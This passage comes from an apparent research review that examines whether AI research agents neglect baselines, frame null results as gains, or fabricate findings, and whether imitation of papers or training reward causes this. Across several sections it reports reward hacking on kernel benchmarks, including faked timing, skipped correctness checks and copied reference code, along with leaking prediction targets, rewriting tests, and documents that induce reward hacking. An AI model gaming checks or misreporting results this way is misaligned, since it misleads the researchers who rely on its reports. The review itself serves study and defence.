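Maier reports that the equal-credit rule was in force but includes no comparison group of agents working under a different rule, so the report can't establish that equal credit made the agents more honest. Comparing studies from before and after the rule would also be hard to interpret, because the project grew from one laboratory to five and then to 35. The low success rate could instead reflect the topics, the laboratories' instructions, weak experiments or unpromising ideas. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues also wrote mainly negative papers, even though they had no community to give them credit. Registered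 reports by human researchers raise a similar difficulty in identifying the cause.

The 22.6% figure shows that agents built on current models can produce a large body of work in which most main hypotheses fail. This counts against any claim that training forces models to report success. It doesn't show whether the same agents would have reported more successes if only positive results had earned credit. Such a credit rule is part of S, unlike a reward that changes the model during training.

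Other findings from the project suggest that the agents were not especially careful in interpreting negative results. According to Maier, 68% of the 552 abstracts that reported null results treated a non-significant result as proof of no effect. Balani and Panda found the same mistake in responses about the study that was too small. The agents' numbers were more reliable than their interpretations, since audits that recomputed headline findings from the saved files reproduced every claim they tested. Equal credit may remove a reason to prefer gains, but an agent could still have a reason to make its result sound conclusive, whether positive or negative.

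The preprint also compared 125 agent studies of continual learning (teaching a model new things without making it forget old ones) with 166 human papers on the subject from major conferences. Only 11% of the agent studies proposed a fix that beat the strongest baseline, compared with 76% of the human papers. Some of this gap comes from a difference in aims, because most of the agent studies diagnosed a problem without proposing a solution.

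Publication could account for much of the rest. The human researchers chose what to submit and their papers then went through peer review, while the agents posted their work on their own server. By the earlier formula, a true success rate of 11% becomes a published rate of 76% if successes are about 26 times as likely to be published as failures. Briggs and colleagues estimated a ratio of ten to a hundred for significant results in political science. The human researchers may also have had better ideas, or weaker baselines. The comparison can't separate these explanations, so it isn't evidence that the agents were more honest or that they were worse at research.

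Differences among the laboratories also suggest that the scaffold affects the results. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) reports that the agents' research was more rigorous than that of humans. In the blinded comparison that Maier describes, two AI models were the judges, and the agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which used a structured process for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from human preprints. The process may be responsible, but the laboratories could also have differed in their topics, models and budgets.

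In some controlled trials within the project, agents that could see one another's scores converged on an early leader's idea instead of exploring others. These trials varied what the agents could see, so they support a causal claim about visible scores, but the project's overall success rate can't support a causal claim about credit.

A similar trial of the credit rule would be straightforward. Researchers could randomly assign copies of the same agents to two communities, one that gives equal credit to all sound results and one that credits only improvements. Both communities would work on the same questions, some involving methods already known to be worthless. If agents in the second community claimed more gains from those methods, the credit rule would be the cause, since the models would be identical.

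## Testing whether the habit comes from imitating published papers

If an agent still neglects its baselines when the prompt is neutral and nobody selects among its runs, the cause is either the model's training or a lack of skill or compute. The published literature is an obvious possible source of the habit, because models are trained on so much of it. Four testable predictions follow from the imitation explanation, but three of them could also come true for other reasons.

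| Prediction | How to check it | What else could produce the same result |
|---|---|---|
| The base model already has the habit | Give a base model the opening of a methods paper and let it write the rest | Other promotional text, such as press releases, or a lack of skill |
| The habit is stronger in subfields with a worse literature | Compare agents' rates with human rates, subfield by subfield | Good baselines may be harder to build in those subfields |
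| The habit persists when nothing rewards it | Use a neutral request and give null results equal credit | Earlier post-training may have left the habit behind |
| The habit shrinks when the training text changes | Train copies of a model on texts that differ only in how often papers have the fault | Very little, if everything else stays the same |

The check on a base model covers only part of the problem, because base models are poor at running experiments and will make up the results they write about. Their choice of baselines and the tone of their abstracts are still informative, and imitation should be strongest in those two features.

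Comparing subfields could help test whether models imitate papers. Suppose 80% of papers in one subfield have weak baselines and 40% in another. A model that copies what it has read should reproduce some of that difference, whereas one that neglects baselines to save compute should do so about equally often in both, provided the baselines need about the same compute. But strong baselines may be harder to identify in one subfield than in the other, which would confound the comparison. McGreivy and Hakim think many researchers in fluid mechanics chose weak solvers partly because it is hard to know which solver is efficient, and an agent could fail for the same reason without having read any of those researchers' papers. The audits of agents so far are also too small for this comparison. Zhang and colleagues examined 117 papers, with only nine on each of 13 topics.

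### The null result gap

Chauhan estimates that 92% of hypotheses in psychology are presented as successful and 36% hold up, so the null result gap, which is the difference between the two, is 56 percentage points.

The 0.36 comes from the Open Science Collaboration, which repeated 100 psychology studies and confirmed about 36% of them. The 0.92 is an assumption about the whole published literature, so the two numbers describe different sets of studies. A failed replication also doesn't prove a hypothesis false, because the repeat may have been too small or differed from the original in an important way.

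Chauhan gives rough gaps of 0.60 for drug discovery and 0.35 for cancer biology, but no estimate for machine learning. Chauhan chose the three fields because their replication records are unusually well documented, and does not claim they represent science as a whole. An estimate for machine learning would require knowing what share of claimed improvements survive a fair comparison. McGreivy and Hakim's ten re-tests can't supply that share because they mostly covered highly cited papers on simple problems.

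Chauhan's second quantity, the *amplification index*, has two definitions under the same name. One is the product of the three assumed factors for retrieval, writing and automated review, 2.18. The other also includes the gap:

0.56 × 1.4 × 1.3 × 1.2 = 1.22.

The first version doesn't depend on the gap, so it would still be 2.18 for a literature with no bias. The second version is 1.22, which is larger than any gap could be, since a difference between two shares can't exceed 1. Chauhan says the index is not a probability, but doesn't make clear what 1.22 means. With the psychology figures, a system that presented all the same hypotheses as successes would widen the gap only to 1 − 0.36 = 0.64, which is 1.14 times its original size. The literature is already so positive that a system has little room to exaggerate its success rate further.

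The three factors are also only loosely connected to evidence. The retrieval factor of 1.4 draws on the experiments that Franco and colleagues followed, in which strong results were 40 percentage points more likely to be published than null results. Chauhan acknowledges that a 40-point difference is not the same as a factor of 1.4. The evaluation factor of 1.2 draws partly on studies in which AI judges preferred whichever answer came first, a preference that would favor positive results only if they came first.

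Chauhan shows that milder factors still give an index of 1.52 or 1.33. This offers limited reassurance because the definition requires every factor to be at least 1, so the index can't reflect a stage that reduces the distortion. Fujimura's wetland study includes such a stage, in which a reviewing model made the agent withdraw a false gain.

Even a carefully measured index would provide little evidence about whether a model inherited the habit from published papers, because retrieval and automated evaluation are part of the scaffold rather than the model. Chauhan's example is ego depletion, the theory that self-control runs out with use. A system that retrieved only the older, favorable papers might propose the theory as promising, even though a large replication across many laboratories found little support for it. A better search tool could fix this without any change to the model's training.

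### Lee's proposed tests

Lee makes much the same untested claim as Chauhan and proposes several experiments. In one, models would estimate the chance of success for each of 200 to 500 completed clinical trials from a public registry, using only the information available when the trial began. Lee expects them to give high probabilities to many trials that failed.

That result alone wouldn't show a bias. Suppose 30% of the trials succeeded and a model gave every trial a 30% chance of success. Its estimate would be too high for every failed trial, but its forecasts would be correct on average. A fairer measure is the average forecast minus the actual success rate. The trials should also have ended after the model's training cutoff, so that their outcomes aren't in its training data. A positive difference would then show optimism, though it could still come from post-training.

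Another proposal would test the prediction about subfields in medicine. For several areas of medicine, researchers would compare the share of positive results in journals with the actual success rate in trial registries, then check whether models make larger errors where the journals are more biased. Lee thinks a positive correlation would be evidence that publication bias directly causes the errors, but that goes too far because trials in the more biased areas might be harder to predict. Still, the test is cheap because it doesn't require training a model, and finding no correlation would count against the imitation explanation.

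Neither of these tests would change the training text. Lee does cite Toniato and colleagues (2025), who added failed chemical reactions to a language model's training data and found that it predicted reactions more accurately, but they did not measure how the model reports its own failures.

### Optimism about research ideas

There is better evidence about how models judge research before anyone carries it out. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) turned 1,099 submissions to the ICLR conference into proposals by removing the results. They used only submissions whose reviewers had broadly agreed about the quality of the methods, and excluded those with middling scores. The resulting set has 641 sound proposals and 458 unsound.

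Twelve language models then judged whether each experimental plan could properly test its hypothesis. On average, they approved 74.0% of the unsound proposals and 91.8% of the sound ones. Overall, they called about 84% of the proposals sound, whereas 58% were sound according to the reviewers' scores. The models varied widely. LLaMA-3.3-70B approved 98% of the unsound proposals, while GPT-5.4 approved 35%.

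The original reviewers had seen the results, so they might have marked down a good plan because it led to a disappointing paper. To check this, Ho and colleagues asked 12 machine-learning researchers to judge 327 of the proposals from the plans alone. The models still approved 64.8% of the proposals that these researchers judged unsound.

The base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3.5-35B behaved similarly, so post-training doesn't seem to have created the optimism in that model. We would expect this if the optimism came from imitating the training text, but the result covers only one family of models and doesn't show that research papers were the part of that text responsible.

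The models might also have approved bad plans because they failed to detect the flaws. When Ho and colleagues introduced severe mismatches between hypothesis and experiment into 100 sound proposals, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. The model can evidently detect obvious flaws, so many of its other mistakes may come from missing subtler ones.

The prompt also had a large effect. When instructed to reject anything not clearly strong, the models approved only 19.9% of the unsound proposals, but their approval of sound ones fell to 36.2%. GPT-5.4 rejected every proposal. A model's optimism under one prompt is therefore weak evidence of a fixed belief about how often research succeeds.

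If models had learned that most hypotheses are true, they should be optimistic about biology as well. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, found the reverse. They gave models up to 16 related experimental results and asked how likely another experiment was to support a specific hypothesis, such as that a given drug reduces a particular gene's activity in one type of cancer cell. Half the hypotheses were supported, but Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol gave probabilities that were too low on average, and their forecasts were not significantly better than answering 50% every time.

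The researchers created the even split deliberately because the original datasets were unbalanced. If most drugs have little effect on most genes, a model that had learned this would look too pessimistic on the test. Telling the models to start from 50% helped modestly. But neither the original forecasts nor this explanation fits a general expectation that nine in ten hypotheses succeed. Models might still predict success when a text reads like a pitch for a new method, so Igoe and colleagues' results are evidence against a simple version of the imitation explanation, but not every version.

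### Hypotheses that predict no effect

A model could also favor positive results by never suggesting that an effect is absent. Bao, Wu and colleagues (*Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, 2026) collected 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. They extracted each preprint's research question and background, but not its hypotheses, and had 26 language models propose hypotheses from that material. They then used a classifier to find *null hypotheses*, defined here as explicit predictions of no relationship, effect or difference.

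Human authors seldom proposed null hypotheses, and every model, including agents that could search the web, proposed them even less often. Bao and colleagues attribute this to training text that lacks unpublished null results, but they didn't test that explanation by changing the text.

If models only copied the literature, they would propose null hypotheses as often as researchers do in published papers, not less often. Bao and colleagues suggest that models compress their training data and lose rare patterns, which is plausible. If 5% of published hypotheses predicted no effect, a model that always gave the most likely kind of hypothesis would never propose a null hypothesis. But a model with that tendency would under-represent anything rare, whether or not publication bias had made it rare.

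The comparison with people isn't quite even, either, because the human hypotheses came from finished papers, whose authors knew their results and could have adjusted the hypotheses to match. The models had only the question and the background. Asking a model to solve a scientific puzzle may also encourage a positive answer, so the prompt could be part of the cause.

Bao and colleagues also left out the preprint server that carries most machine-learning papers, partly because most of its papers don't test hypotheses in the traditional way. A methods paper rarely states a null hypothesis explicitly. The nearest equivalent would be an agent proposing that a popular method is no better than a simple baseline, and the agent could propose this without using any of the phrases the classifier detects.

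Bao and colleagues analyzed 39 million papers and found that, in medicine and social science, the share of abstracts without any null claim had been falling but rose after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. They attribute the rise to language models. The timing fits, but other changes in publishing could have contributed. If Bao and colleagues are right, the next generation of models will learn from a more one-sided literature than the last, which could make the bias worse.

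### Why optimism about ideas is not bias in experiments

Overrating an idea is a different fault from misreporting its test, and an agent that overrates ideas but reports results honestly would report more failures. Suppose 20 of 100 ideas would work. A careful judge picks 25 of the 100, including 15 that work, and an optimistic judge picks 85, including 19 that work. If both run fair tests and report every result, the careful judge has a 60% success rate and the optimist has a 22% success rate. The optimist's papers would therefore look much less like the published literature. The low share of supported hypotheses among the 936 agents is compatible with this pattern.

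Optimism could still bias experiments indirectly. An agent that expects its method to win may treat a null result as a bug and keep changing the method until it beats the baseline. Miao and colleagues saw something like this when agents with assigned beliefs dismissed estimates that contradicted those beliefs. An agent with low expectations might accept the same null result immediately.

Testing whether the two faults occur together requires measuring both in the same models. Two of the models that Ho and colleagues tested also appear in the audit by Zhang and colleagues. GPT-5.4 approved 35% of the unsound proposals, and Codex, running the same model, had mismatches between paper and records in 5% of its papers. Claude Opus 4.6 approved 72%, and Claude Code, running that model, had mismatches in 31%. The model that approved more unsound proposals also had more mismatches, but with only two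 models, that would happen by chance half the time. Most of the mismatches also weren't clear cases of positive framing.

### Text that changed what models did

None of the studies discussed so far changes only the training text. Some experiments do, but they concern other habits. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) is the closest to research ideas. The researchers trained a small model on about 10,600 pairs of ideas, labelled with which idea had the better published score on a benchmark. After training, the model picked the better-scoring idea in 77.1% of new pairs, compared with 61.1% for the much larger GPT-5.

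Training on the published record can therefore change how a model judges ideas. The labels also carry over any faults in the published scores, so if a leaderboard lists a badly tuned version of an old method, the model learns that the old method loses. Mule and colleagues found that their model didn't rely simply on which idea was newer. But they didn't check how many of the winners would still win if the methods were tuned equally, and their model never ran an experiment.

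A 2025 experiment at the AI company Anthropic comes closer to showing that training text can change a model's behavior. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues studied reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task while defeating its purpose. They had a language model write two large collections of documents about Claude, Anthropic's model. One described a fictional world in which Claude always reward hacks when it can, and the other described a world in which it never does. The documents discussed reward hacking but contained no examples of it.

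The researchers continued training several pretrained models on one collection or the other. They then gave them tasks that invited reward hacking, such as writing a persuasive review of a phone from its specifications. Exaggerating the phone's features or playing down reported problems counted as a hack, which makes this task quite similar to positive framing. The table shows how often two of the models reward hacked across all the tasks.

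| Model | No added documents | Documents saying Claude reward hacks | Documents saying Claude never does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest test model | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Claude Haiku | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |

Reading about the behavior roughly doubled it in both models. The two collections used similar vocabulary, so words about reward hacking alone are unlikely to explain the difference in their effects. However, a slightly smaller model didn't hack more after reading that Claude hacks, and the smallest model didn't hack less after reading that Claude never does.

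Ordinary post-training then removed most of the effect. Hu and colleagues tried several versions, some using example answers and others using reinforcement learning for helpful, honest and harmless behavior. The most serious behavior, rewriting the tests that grade a program, returned to zero or close to it. The increase in deception also disappeared, except for a small rise in deceptive reasoning (from 0.1% to 1.5%) under one version. Slight increases in reward hacking remained under every version, but some may be due to chance. Hu and colleagues expect a full commercial process, which combines both kinds of training, to remove more.

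A further test suggests that an effect can persist even when it is no longer visible. The researchers first trained models to be helpful, and afterward all of them showed little sign of pursuing reward. They then rewarded the models for solutions that included hacks. All the models hacked more, but those that had read the pro-hacking documents reasoned about reward much more often than the others. If weak baselines worked in the same way, a model might learn the habit from papers, lose most of it in post-training, and recover it quickly once a reward favored it. The explanation would then need both imitation and reward.

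### Follow-ups in 2026

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, each on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They varied only the text about AI, starting at the beginning of pretraining. They then asked each version which of two actions, one acceptable and one harmful, an AI assistant would take in various situations, such as designing its own successor.

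| Training text | Harmful choices on topics covered by the added documents | Harmful choices on other topics |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The added documents made up only about 1% of the text. Adding good examples had a much larger effect than removing the ordinary discussion of AI, and the effect also extended to topics the documents didn't cover. The benefit remained after post-training. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the model trained with the good examples chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

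But post-training reversed one of the results. The model trained on text about badly behaved AI behaved worse than the ordinary model before post-training and better afterward. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier for later training to target. Similarly, a base model trained on more papers with weak baselines could neglect baselines less after post-training, so testing only the base model could give the wrong answer about the finished product.

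Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a gap between what a model says and does after training on documents. Models that learn to reward hack often start to misbehave in unrelated ways, such as framing a colleague for misconduct. To try to prevent this, Jose and Stastny trained a model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model came to describe reward hacking favorably and kept doing so when challenged.

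They then used reinforcement learning on coding problems whose tests were wrong, so that the model could pass only by cheating. It learned to cheat faster than a model trained without the documents. It also misbehaved more in unrelated situations, although a short statement in the training prompt that cheating was acceptable prevented this side effect in the model trained without the documents. In another experiment, documents linked reward hacking with particular ethical views. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create a new association much more reliably than they can override an old one.

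Asking a model what it thinks of careful tuning is therefore a poor test of whether it uses weak baselines. A model trained on essays praising strong baselines might recommend them in conversation and still skip them in its own experiments. Jose and Stastny also cite Korbak and colleagues, who found that the effects of adding documents late in pretraining often don't survive post-training, so the persistence that Tice and colleagues observed may not be typical.

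### How papers differ from these documents

The documents in the Anthropic experiment described a behavior without demonstrating it, and they attributed it to the model itself. Machine-learning papers contain actual weak comparisons, made by human researchers and almost never described as weak. A model could respond to the documents by acting as it has read that it acts, and to the papers by continuing a familiar pattern. Because these processes differ, evidence for one is only indirect evidence for the other.

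The amount and placement of the text also differ. Hu and colleagues trained their models on up to 150 million tokens about a single subject, repeated three times and all placed at the end of pretraining. They name this artificial prominence as a limitation. Papers with weak baselines are scattered throughout a model's training data, which should weaken their influence. But there are a great many of them, and they demonstrate the habit directly. It isn't clear which matters more.

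The tests also measured short written answers or a choice between two actions, whereas an agent neglects a baseline over hours or days of work, as it sees error messages, partial results and a shrinking budget. A tendency that shifts a one-page product review might not noticeably affect how many settings an agent tries.

Weak baselines are harder to filter out of training text than discussion of AI, which Tice and colleagues filtered with word lists that flagged about 9% of the documents. A paper with a weak baseline uses the same words as a paper with a strong one, and McGreivy and Hakim had to read the papers they graded. Adding papers with well-tuned baselines and clearly reported null results would be easier, and in the experiment by Tice and colleagues, adding text had a larger effect than filtering it.

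The growing literature about research agents is the published text that most resembles the Anthropic documents. It describes AI systems that invent results, pick their best runs and skip baselines, and future models will probably train on it. If descriptions of a model's behavior influence models as they did in these experiments, a future agent could pick up the habit from accounts of earlier agents, even if human researchers had stopped using weak baselines.

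## Testing whether the habit comes from reward during training

In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring kind of attempt more likely. Whether this teaches a model to neglect its baselines depends on how the developer calculates the score.

### Three ways to score an experiment

Suppose an agent runs both the new method and the baseline, and its reward is the difference between them:

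reward = method's score − baseline's score.

Lowering the baseline by one point then raises the reward as much as improving the method by one point. The invented agent with the image classifier would get a reward of 91.8 − 91.1 = 0.7, but only 0.2 if it had tuned the baseline up to 91.6%. Suppose the agent has ten spare hours of compute, which would add 0.3 points to whichever method gets them. Spending them on the new method raises the reward by 0.3 and spending them on the baseline lowers it by 0.3, so even leaving them unused gives a higher reward than making the comparison fair. The agent can get the higher reward without sabotage, simply by running the baseline once with default settings.

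If a developer measures the baseline before training starts and doesn't let the agent change it, the agent gains nothing from a weak baseline. A developer could also have a person or another model rate the finished paper and use that rating as the reward.

| Reward | Effect of a weak baseline on the reward | Effect of positive framing on the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Gain over a baseline the agent runs | Raises it | None if a program calculates the gain, but raises it if the agent reports its own |
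| Score against a fixed outside baseline | None | The same as above |
| A reviewer's rating of the paper | Raises it if the reviewer likes large gains and misses the weakness | Raises it if the reviewer likes positive results and doesn't check the logs |

Fixing the baseline removes the incentive to weaken it, even if the baseline is weak. In GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, each attempt's score is compared with the average for a group of attempts at the same task. Subtracting a fixed baseline from every score in the group doesn't change the differences between them. A weak fixed baseline would still make the final result look more impressive. It would also affect training if the reward were all or nothing, because mediocre ideas that beat the baseline would get the same reward as excellent ones.

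A reward can only strengthen something the model already does some of the time, so what the model learned from papers still matters. Many reinforcement learning methods penalize a model for moving away from its starting point. In an idealized version of such training, the odds that the model neglects the baseline end up at

new odds = old odds × e^(extra reward / β),

where β is the strength of the penalty. If the extra reward for neglect is three times β, the odds rise by a factor of about 20. A model that neglected its baseline 5% of the time would end up doing so 51% of the time, and one that started at 20% would end up at 83%. Real training rarely reaches this ideal, but the example shows why imitation and reward can both contribute to the same habit.

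### Speed-ups over slow reference code

Some of the clearest examples of large gains over weak baselines come from kernels, programs that each carry out a single operation on a graphics processor. Writing a fast kernel is difficult, and speed is easy to measure. KernelBench, a widely used benchmark, has 250 tasks, each with reference code in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. A new kernel's speed-up is the reference code's running time divided by the new kernel's running time, so slower reference code makes the speed-up larger.

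In February 2025, Sakana AI released a system that writes such kernels. Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025) reported in *The AI CUDA Engineer* that it matched or beat the reference code on 186 of the 250 tasks. The median speed-up in their abstract, 1.52 times, covers only those 186 tasks. Over all 250, the median was 1.34 times.

The choice of baseline could reverse the result. On tasks involving whole neural networks, the median kernel was 1.29 times as fast as ordinary PyTorch code, but only 0.92 times as fast as the same PyTorch code optimized by PyTorch's automatic compiler. Lange, Prasad and colleagues reported both comparisons and noted that the compiled version isn't always faster than the ordinary one, especially on simple tasks.

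The system searched for fast kernels by having several language models propose them. A program tested and timed the kernels, and the next prompt included some of the fastest correct ones. The models' weights never changed, so any bias in the results came from the scaffold, the benchmark or habits the models already had. The search is therefore an example of selection among finished runs, not reward during training.

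Sakana soon had to correct its claims. Hackster's updated article, *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, quotes a statement in which the company apologized and said that the system had found a flaw in the evaluation code that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. Sakana also mentioned other exploits in the benchmark's tasks, but the one fault it described in detail concerned correctness, not slow reference code.

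Slow reference code is much more prominent in Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025), *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, which tested a later version of the system on KernelBench's 200 simpler tasks. They list 88 tasks as flawed, 74 of them at least partly because of an inefficient baseline. The count of 74 is approximate because a language model decided which baselines were inefficient. The average speed-up was 3.13 times across all the tasks, but 1.49 times without the flawed ones. If both figures are plain averages, the flawed tasks averaged about 5.2 times.

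One of the flawed tasks is to multiply a matrix by a diagonal matrix, which has zeros everywhere except along one diagonal. The quick method is to multiply each row of the ordinary matrix by a single number, but the reference code doesn't do this. For two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices, a full multiplication takes a billion individual multiplications, while the shortcut takes a million. The system's kernel used the shortcut and was 51 times as fast as the reference code. The slow reference code probably also explains the gain of at least 50 times that Sakana's original announcement claimed for this operation.

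The kernel does run faster, and its output on this task can be correct. But the speedup is little evidence of the system's skill at writing kernels, because a programmer could have made the same change in ordinary PyTorch. Humans wrote the benchmark's slow code, and the system had no control over it. A fixed outside baseline can therefore remove the incentive to weaken a baseline and still reward a system for finding tasks where the baseline is already weak.

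The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab, which developed the benchmark, later revised it. According to the lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, dozens of problems had finished within microseconds, so starting a kernel could take longer than the computation itself, and speed-ups on those problems didn't accurately measure the kernels' quality. The lab made the problems larger, rewrote tasks with steps that canceled each other out, and published a way to recognize impossible claims.

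The method compares a kernel with the hardware's limits. Multiplying two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns takes about 137 billion arithmetic operations. One widely used graphics processor can perform at most about 990 trillion a second at the relevant precision, so the multiplication needs at least 0.138 milliseconds. Moving the data takes at least 0.029 milliseconds but can happen at the same time. If a kernel appears to finish in less than 0.138 milliseconds, something is wrong with the measurement. This limit doesn't depend on the quality of the reference code.

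Even so, a better yardstick doesn't stop all cheating. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) scores kernels against hardware limits, but its developers still saw agents manipulate the timing. A person now reviews every kernel before it can become a new baseline. In *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026), some early runs showed speed-ups of more than 1,000 times because the kernel could return saved answers instead of recalculating them. The researchers then added rules against such tricks to every agent's prompt.

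A fixed baseline can also perform differently when the software around it changes. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) compared its own kernels with Sakana's archive of about 30,000 kernels. It used a newer version of PyTorch than Sakana had, which can change how fast the reference code runs, and it measured time differently. The study did not adjust Sakana's reported speed-ups, but it removed kernels that a review had classified as gaming the benchmark or merely calling PyTorch. For each of 59 problems, it went through Sakana's kernels from fastest to slowest until one passed the review or none were left.

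### Models that learned to inflate the score

Reinforcement learning, in which the reward does change the model, has produced similar tricks on kernel tasks. *Kevin* (2025) describes a model trained on 180 KernelBench tasks. Training raised the share of correct kernels from 56% to 82%, but reward hacking was common. For example, the model could copy the reference code instead of writing a kernel. The researchers added strict automatic checks to prevent this.

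*CUDA-L1* (2025) reports that a model earned a large reward during reinforcement learning by interfering with the timing. This made its code appear 18 times faster with no change in the actual computation. The researchers warn that people often have to inspect the code carefully to notice such behavior. They also released faster reference code for KernelBench to give later work stronger baselines.

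Models can exploit rewards on other research tasks too. Mule and colleagues trained a small model to predict which of two research ideas would score higher. Reinforcement learning alone led to consistent reward hacking and incomplete reasoning. They then trained the model on example explanations before using reinforcement learning, and this imitation step helped correct the problem.

Together with the earlier finding that a model rewarded for passing faulty tests learned to cheat, these cases make the reward explanation plausible. If the reward were the margin over a baseline, a model that learns to inflate its own method's score could presumably also learn to neglect the baseline. But KernelBench supplies the reference code, so the kernel models had no baseline to tune or neglect. These cases also don't test whether a model learns to describe a null result as a gain. Falsifying a measurement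 is more serious than neglecting a baseline or misdescribing a null result, and developers may train against it without affecting the other two.

### Training on experimental results

In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) came closer to rewarding research itself. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-30B to propose better ideas for machine-learning experiments. Another language model turned each idea into code, a program ran the experiment, and the result became the reward. Only the model proposing ideas learned from the results.

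One task was to improve the training of a small language model with 124 million parameters. The reward was 1 divided by the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. The other task was to improve a reinforcement learning method that teaches a model with 1.5 billion parameters to solve mathematics problems, with accuracy as the reward. On both tasks, an idea received no reward if its code failed. The researchers supplied the baselines and the evaluation code. During early development, models had repeatedly changed the network so that it could see the text it was supposed to predict. To prevent this, the researchers froze the evaluation settings and redesigned the final test.

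Training raised the average reward on both tasks, but the best idea in each round showed no clear improvement.

| | Before training | After training | Supplied baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward, mathematics task | 0.253 | 0.343 | 0.480 |
| Average reward, text task | 0.194 | 0.246 | 0.307 |
| Ideas on the text task that used one of two common changes | 51 of 128 | 119 of 128 | – |

Even after training, the average idea scored lower than the unchanged baseline, partly because failed code counts as zero. If every idea that ran had matched the baseline's 48% on the mathematics task, an average of 25.3% would mean that 53% of ideas ran, and 34.3% would mean that 71% did. The whole increase could therefore have come from the model proposing ideas that were easier to code, without any of them being better.

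The changes in the model's behavior fit this interpretation. Early in training, ideas that followed longer reasoning were less likely to run. The model's reasoning then became much shorter, and by the end, 93% of its ideas on the text task involved one of two simple changes, either replacing one standard component with another or averaging the network's weights over the course of training. Si and colleagues tried adding earlier results to the prompt, rewarding longer reasoning and penalizing similar ideas, but saw no clear early gains and stopped those trials.

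Rewarding experimental results therefore taught the model to favor safe changes that reliably run. Agents in earlier studies also gave up on ambitious ideas, but that could have had other causes. Si and colleagues didn't test a reward based on the gain over a baseline that the agent had to set up itself. Under that reward, the same preference might well lead a model to leave the baseline alone, since that takes no work and can't fail.

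Their study also included a separate search, without training, which shows how a fixed baseline can make a result look stronger than it is. The best recipe from this search trained the small language model to the target loss in 19.7 minutes, compared with 35.9 minutes for the supplied baseline. But the best human entry on the public leaderboard took 2.1 minutes, so the recipe was still more than nine times slower than the best known method. Si and colleagues report all three figures in the same table, but an agent could make its result look better by reporting only the first two.

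On the mathematics task, the best search result was 69.4%, compared with 48.0% for the baseline. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced it by finding a simpler training objective that worked better and then carefully tuning its settings. The search tried 500 ideas while the baseline kept its supplied settings, so the original method might achieve some of the 21.4-point gain with better settings. A more informative comparison is with the best student in a Stanford course that had the same assignment, who reached 68.8%.

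Si and colleagues trained a model on research outcomes but didn't measure how it would then treat baselines, because the model had no control over the baseline. The kernel studies have the same limitation. To test the reward explanation directly, researchers would have to train an agent on research outcomes, then give it a new problem and record how much effort it puts into its own baseline.

### Training on a reviewer's scores

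A reward based on reviews raises a different problem, because it depends on the paper as well as the experiment. In *CycleResearcher*, Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2024) first trained writing models on 12,696 machine-learning papers, nearly all accepted at recent conferences. They separately trained a reviewing model on human reviews of submissions to ICLR 2024. A writing model then produced three papers from each of many reading lists, and the reviewing model scored them. Further training made the writing model more likely to produce papers like the highest-scoring of each three and less likely to produce papers like the lowest-scoring.

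Either stage of this process could lead the model to write papers with weak baselines. The first exposes it to whatever faults the accepted papers have, and the second rewards whatever the reviewing model scores highly. Comparing the finished model with the version that had only the first stage would show what the reward added. Weng and colleagues made this comparison for review scores, and the reward stage raised the average from 5.12 to 5.36 out of 10. One could also count the baselines in each version's papers and the abstracts that mention a null result.

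However, we could learn little from such a count about agents that run real experiments, because CycleResearcher made up its results. Weng and colleagues required this to save training time, and disclosed it. A real experiment limits what an honest paper can claim. Without one, the model could write whatever result the reviewing model would score highest, and if large gains scored higher, training would reward inventing them.

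When Weng and colleagues generated 100 papers and kept those the reviewing model scored highest, the average score rose from 5.36 to 7.02, about seven times the gain from the reward stage of training. The same model gave human-written papers accepted at conferences an average of 5.69. But three human experts gave CycleResearcher papers selected this way an average of 4.8, below the average of about 5.5 for ICLR submissions. The sample was small and the two sets of scores may not be directly comparable, but the reviewing model seems to have rated the selected papers much more highly than people did.

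### Whether reviewers prefer positive results

A reviewer's rating encourages positive framing only if the reviewer gives positive results higher scores for the same quality of work. To find out, researchers could write several versions of a paper with the same question, method, baselines and number of runs. One version would report a real gain and another a null result. A third would contain the same numbers as the null version but describe them as a gain. Then

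preference for positive results = rating of the real gain − rating of the honest null result

reward for positive framing = rating of the disguised null result − rating of the honest null result.

Suppose the three versions received scores of 6.0, 5.2 and 5.8. The reviewer would favor positive results by 0.8 points, and an agent could gain 0.6 points just by changing the wording. If the disguised version received 4.5 instead, the reviewer would still favor positive results by 0.8 points but would penalize positive framing by 0.7. Measuring only the preference for positive results would miss this difference.

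The earlier audits offer only indirect evidence. Automated reviewers credited honest negative results in one and overlooked a worse score described as an "improvement" in another, but neither audit compared papers that differ only in their results. A reviewing model trained on human reviews, like the one for CycleResearcher, might also learn any preference the human reviewers had, because those reviewers saw the results before scoring the papers.

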